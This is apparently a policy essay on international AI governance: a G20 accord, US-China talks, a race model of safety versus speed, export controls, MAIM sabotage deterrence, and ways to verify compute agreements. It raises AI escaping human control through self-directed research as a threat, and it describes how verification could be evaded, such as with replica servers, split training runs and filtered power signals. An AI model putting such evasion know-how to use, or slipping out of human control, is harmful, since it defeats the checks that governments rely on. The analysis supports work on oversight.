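In September 2026 the United States persuaded the whole G20, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, to support its approach to AI. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), members agreed to rely on existing regulators instead of creating new ones for AI, though they still disagreed about oversight and safety. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) opens with AI's benefits for industry, productivity and growth, and the objectives attached to it are voluntary (G20, 2026). The UAE is not a G20 member, but its policy already fits the U.S. approach.

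The agreement did not mean that Washington and Beijing trusted each other on safety. In the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the leading American companies' models "distorted". It accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). A Chinese official who believes this will see a proposal for common safety limits as another restriction on China, like export controls.

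The United States and China have discussed AI risks directly, with modest results. Their officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, and neither side wanted to give AI that control anyway, but it dealt with military use, which Bletchley and the UN panel do not cover. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a broader, non-binding plan for military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and The Star reported that September that AI was expected to be a main subject of their next meeting, in Washington.

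Britain has proposed a more demanding agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

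Disclosure and independent checks would fill gaps that every agreement so far has left open. The G20 is a reasonable place to seek them because China, Saudi Arabia and the United States all belong to it, but Britain would have to bring in the UAE separately. G20 members had also agreed only three months earlier to be cautious about new regulators, which makes this harder. Burnham could try to get around this by asking existing bodies to do the work, which would be the Cyberspace Administration in China and probably SDAIA in Saudi Arabia. The compact is still a proposal, and its value will depend on whether "disclosure" means reporting to other governments or posting a short statement on a company's website.

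### Who must report to whom

The table covers public rules and promises for the five matters most relevant to frontier AI. Governments and armed forces may have secret arrangements, particularly for military systems.

| | China | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | No known duty to report a run; companies file public services with the Cyberspace Administration before launch | No known duty | No known duty |
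| Incidents | Network operators report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, usually within four hours; AI providers report illegal output; no known duty for other dangerous model behaviour | Some duties for data breaches; no known duty for AI incidents | Companies report harmful leaks of personal data to SDAIA within 72 hours; no known duty for AI incidents |
| Model weights | Theft may count as a cyber incident; no known duty to report before publishing weights | No known duty; G42 sets its own security levels | No known duty; unpublished American licence conditions may apply at Humain |
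| Outside tests | The Cyberspace Administration reviews content tests; no known requirement to test for weapons or loss of control | No known requirement; G42 promises annual external reviews | No known requirement |
| Military use | No public duty to report to a civilian or foreign body | No public duty | No public duty |

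## What more competitors mean for safety, and what could be verified

A developer that takes time over safety may lose to one that doesn't, and government and company commitments so far do little to change that. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, which helps show when another competitor makes a race more dangerous and whether the Gulf states count as competitors.

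### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

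A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

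s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (n × e),

up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose 1 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1, which is complete safety. Three teams choose 1 ÷ (3 × 0.5) = 2/3, so the third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to one in three. However, two teams only just reach complete safety with these values, and if μ were 1.5, three teams would also choose it. Enmity (e) matters as much as the number of teams because the formula multiplies the two. Two teams with e = 0.75 take the same risk as three with e = 0.5.

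The paper also gives formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What teams know about capabilities | Risk with 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. An extra team usually adds risk too. But if skill matters a great deal (μ = 3) and each team knows only its own capability, a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

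### How far the model fits

The model treats the race as a single event with one winner. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If so, coming second is less damaging, e is lower and teams can be more cautious. It also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, which makes China less committed to the race than many in Washington assume.

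The model understates the danger from losing teams because, in it, only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a developer months behind the leader can release an AI system that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

It also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Some precautions do, as when Moonshot accepted a weaker model to limit hacking, but others help a company sell its product, because customers want AI that does what they ask.

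It's also unclear what counts as a team. The Gulf might be the third if teams are countries, but if they are companies, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone. In the no-information version, going from 12 teams to 13 raises the risk only from 83% to 85%. These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, since no one can measure e or μ for real developers. The model is more useful for working out what raises or lowers the risk.

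### Whether the Gulf adds a team

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up:

s = lead ÷ e, up to 1.

This version fits 2026 better than the others, since developers release models every few months and test each other's models. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.7, and e is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Adding a Gulf developer with a capability of 0.3 doesn't change that choice, because the runner-up is still at 0.7. The Gulf's own models are at least that far behind.

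Gulf compute can still change the race by helping an existing competitor. Raising the leader's capability to 1.0 increases the leader's safety to 0.6, while raising the runner-up's capability to 0.8 reduces it to 0.2. So who rents the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh matters more than whether either city has its own frontier laboratory. A Chinese tenant would probably narrow the gap between China and the United States. An American tenant would widen it, but could narrow the gap between American companies, for example if the tenant were the second-place company.

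The Gulf investor MGX owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and would profit if any of them won. It has no known say over how they train or test their models, so its indifference to which one wins hardly affects their choices and does little to reduce enmity between them.

For now, the Gulf mainly supplies existing teams. A Gulf government could suddenly become a team itself by seizing a cluster it hosts and the model on it, though it would have trouble keeping up afterwards.

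### Denial by export control

American export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from catching up, which in the model gives the leader more room for safety. The controls seem to have some effect. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of compute both because of the controls and because they have less capital. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, well above Alibaba's three-year budget, so the controls explain only part of the shortage.

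A bigger lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. The chip rules don't require that, and American companies also race one another.

Critics of export controls usually object that they push China to do without American technology. Beijing has responded to the controls with money and guaranteed customers for Chinese chips. This has done Washington little harm so far, because Huawei's output in 2026 is still under 4% of Nvidia's. The long-term harm could be greater, since Washington has no power to license, count or locate a chip that Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

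Denial may also increase distrust. If a control widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises e from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Nobody knows whether the real effect is that large, but Chinese state media already describe American safety rules as a means of control, which suggests that some goodwill has been lost.

The United States can restrict chip exports and still pursue international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could check how buyers use its chips, it could replace country-wide bans with narrower limits and sell more chips. It could then offer access to chips in exchange for inspections. That offer may appeal to Beijing less than Washington hopes, though, because Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200s out of the mainland when it could have had them.

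CNAS recommends keeping American technology out of Chinese AI, opening diplomatic channels with Beijing, and preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first. In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. Chinese officials who read the other two recommendations may question the purpose of those talks.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Another approach is to threaten the AI projects themselves. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended it later that year.

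The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. A state that had it alone might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and then, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected such attacks would not try to get superintelligence alone.

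MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state would attack a rival's AI project before it caused harm, instead of retaliating afterwards. It can work even if the target never learns who attacked it. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. States would tell each other in advance how they would respond as a project approached that point. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to slow the race for some years and to push governments towards inspections, since a government that lets inspectors in has less reason to fear being attacked by mistake.

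Critics doubt several steps of this argument:

- Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that feared an attack might also hurry to finish first.
- AI Frontiers describes two ways to misjudge a rival. A government could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a dash to superintelligence. It could also miss an advance in algorithms, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials.
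- Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is a critic of the scheme who, with Oscar Delaney, has questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.
- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects sabotage to slow AI progress but not to stop it for good. It also warns that if developers protect their projects well against hackers, missiles will be the only threat left.

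Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested that threat.

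They are probably right about imprecise threats, but their answer on observation is weaker. It is easy to see that a power station has shut down, but AI takes over research gradually, inside buildings that look the same from outside whether people or machines choose the experiments. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such schemes assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. MAIM also requires each side to watch the other's capability closely, which in the race model is more dangerous than complete ignorance, though the model leaves out sabotage.

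Misunderstandings happen easily, even in peacetime. A CNAS report recommended that American officials use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Within days, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, described the report as suggesting military strikes. A military planner in Beijing might read the report the same way.

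Two proposals from RAND researchers avoid threats against AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and to make their societies better able to absorb the harm AI might do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours hardening the AI industry and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Either plan would reduce the pressure to strike first, but neither would stop a developer from building AI it could not control.

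### What the attacks on data centres show

Iran's attacks in 2026 showed that a state can put commercial data centres out of action for months with drones and missiles. They are poor evidence for MAIM, because Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting American allies in the Gulf and using up their air defences. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* adds that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and that the data centres hit by a few of them early in the war may have been targets of convenience.

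The attacks also took place in small countries close to Iran. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, data centres inside the United States and China are likely to be safer from all but the most aggressive attacks. An attacker there would be starting a war with a nuclear power.

This difference puts the Gulf in an awkward position in any system of deterrence. If China or another state wanted to damage an American AI project without attacking American territory, a large American cluster in Abu Dhabi would be the obvious target. Losing the cluster might do little to stop the project, since the developer would have most of its chips at home and copies of the weights elsewhere. The UAE would suffer much of the damage from a dispute between other countries.

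### Verified agreement

A third answer is for states to agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. In the race model, teams choose low safety because each expects the others to do the same, so an enforceable agreement could let all of them choose more safety. The model also suggests that inspectors should check whether a developer follows the safety rules while revealing as little as possible about its capabilities.

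Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that developers are telling the truth about the computing they declare and that nobody is doing large-scale computing without declaring it. They look only at projects that use thousands of chips for months, and describe six kinds of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The personnel methods could start soon, but people could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more work on them.

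Four of the proposed methods matter most for China and the Gulf.

A chip register records each chip's serial number, owner and location. The easiest place to start one is the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could follow new chips from a few sites.

Someone then has to check that the chips are still where the register puts them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose picking serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 of them finds at least one missing with probability

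1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

If it has sold only 1% of its chips, the same request would reveal a missing chip 26% of the time. Removing chips is not a great burden, since one American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year. But Beijing would be unlikely to send chips to an American embassy, so an international agreement would need a neutral office.

Chips already in use are the main weakness of a register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners elsewhere. A register would miss smuggled chips unless their owners admitted having them, and Huawei's chips unless China opened its factories and sales records.

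**Inspections.** An inspector at a data centre can count racks, compare serial numbers with the register and check that machines are running. The third check matters because of an alleged fraud in the Supermicro smuggling case. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the 2026 indictment accuses the defendants of filling a site with non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers on them, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

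Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate live video. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Inspectors can only check data centres they know about. Satellites reliably find those above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), mostly by their cooling equipment. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and satellites could miss a cluster of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first task to fail as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute.

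**Workload reports.** Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. An operator could keep a list of every large job, with its size and purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a dishonest operator could falsify such a list, or split one forbidden training run into several innocent-looking jobs. A detailed record would be much better evidence if inspectors could check it by rerunning part of the job. But the record might expose a developer's methods, so inspectors would need to check it on machines that both sides trusted.

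Electricity use is an independent check on whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about once a second in one example in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm. But the equipment that delivers the power can filter out that frequency before it reaches the meter.

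Software can also classify jobs from their use of power, network and memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports 95% accuracy at recognising AI training in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to hide what they were doing. Even without evasion, if 10 jobs in 1,000 were forbidden and the software misclassified 5% of both forbidden and permitted jobs, 49 or 50 of its roughly 59 alarms would be false. Its accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers, as a Chinese company renting small amounts of computing power in several countries might do.

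*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which a device on the network cables records traffic for later comparison with the declared work. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The design is still schematic.

The fourth method, **location checks**, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It is cheap, and physics sets its basic limit.

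### Finding a chip by signal delay

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest distance = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

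A signal travels at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres of the server. Abu Dhabi and Shenzhen are roughly 6,000 kilometres apart, and a round trip between them takes at least 2 × 6,000 ÷ 300 = 40 milliseconds, so if a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip that signed it can't be in Shenzhen.

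Signals in ordinary glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. A careful inspector would still use the larger figure, which is based on the speed of light, because Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone with unusually fast connections could make a chip look closer than it is.

Most of Iran is also within 1,500 kilometres of Abu Dhabi, so one server isn't enough to show that a chip is in the UAE. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors can combine measurements from several servers. Some of these methods still work if an adversary controls some of the servers. A server in the same city helps most, since a reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of it.

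A slow reply proves much less. The chip could be far away, the network could be busy, or someone could be delaying the signal on purpose. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but can't prove that it is somewhere else. It also fails if someone copies the secret key and uses another device near the server to answer. Chips in a lorry or a warehouse cannot reply at all.

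Cost is not a serious obstacle to location checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Nvidia is building a version for its Blackwell chips, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Owners would not have to reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a device could report only that it is inside a permitted area.

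But a chip in Abu Dhabi can pass the test while a developer in Shenzhen uses it remotely. The table shows the limits of each method.

| Method | Old chips | Chinese chips | Rented capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Missing unless owners declare them | Missing unless China reports them | Shows the owner, not the user |
| Inspection | Works at known sites | Works only if China admits inspectors | Shows machines, not who controls the tenant |
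| Workload report | Needs outside sensors if the chip lacks secure features | Needs outside sensors or Chinese security features that others trust | Works if operators report honestly and compare notes |
| Location check | Needs a secure key that some old chips lack | Needs Huawei to build it in | Passes even if the user is abroad |

For rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. This would fit the American rule of November 2026, which depends on that number. An auditor would still have to find out who was behind a front company.

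Old and Chinese chips are a harder problem. Baker and colleagues think owners might have to replace chips that lack adequate security, or attach outside devices to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty with a simpler remedy. If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. That would work on any chip at a known site, but owners would lose a lot of money.

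The available methods are good enough to verify a limited agreement about large, declared data centres with Nvidia's newer chips. Verifying a worldwide ban on training runs above a certain size would require China to open its chip industry to inspectors and governments to accept some risk of hidden sites.

### What host states could offer or demand

Inspectors need permission to enter a country, and a chip register requires customs records and company files that only the local authorities can demand. Avellar and Grunewald say that a foreign government's refusal to cooperate could make tracing impractical once chips belong to a foreign company. A host state can therefore help with verification even if it builds no frontier models.

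The hopeful view is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could help start a verification system before the United States and China agree on one. Both governments can act quickly, and much of their AI infrastructure is still unbuilt. Installing power sensors and network devices at the Abu Dhabi campus during construction would be cheaper than adding them later. The UAE could also host location servers, give inspectors electricity records and require cloud companies to report their largest customers.

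The Gulf also has working relations with both the United States and China. Baker and colleagues want small computing clusters that rival states can secure together and use to check each other's claims. The United States and China might not accept a cluster on each other's territory, but both might accept one in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. Because Huawei already runs data centres in Saudi Arabia, engineers could test the same methods there on Chinese and American equipment.

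In return, the hosts could ask for a dependable supply of chips, a role in writing the rules, access to test results for the models in their countries, and help with air defence. They would also want protection from lost income, because a treaty might require an owner to switch off a data centre. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) used the attacks to argue for new technological alliances, which could include promises like these.

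Sceptics can point out that the hosts have little reason to volunteer for inspections. G42 already gets American chips without licences or public reporting duties, so inspections would burden it without bringing it more chips. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh also earn money by renting out compute, and the people who would supervise the inspectors are close to the people who own the data centres. Because the host controls access, it could delay inspectors, warn an operator or ask for more money each year. Whistleblowers would be a weaker safeguard than in the United States, because most private-sector workers in the Gulf are foreigners who could lose their right to stay along with their jobs.

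Security is another obstacle to verification, since an inspector's floor plan of a data centre would be valuable to Iran. The UAE has considered putting data centres inside mountains, which would protect them from drones but also make them harder to see from space and give officials a good excuse to keep their locations secret.

The sceptical view fits both governments' behaviour so far, since neither has publicly offered this kind of access. Even a willing host could verify only what happened on its own territory, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, while much of China's is in China. Abu Dhabi could still test the hopeful view at little cost by letting independent auditors measure power use and customer shares at the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. If they could do so without exposing OpenAI's models or the site's defences, negotiators in Washington and Beijing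 would have a working example to discuss.
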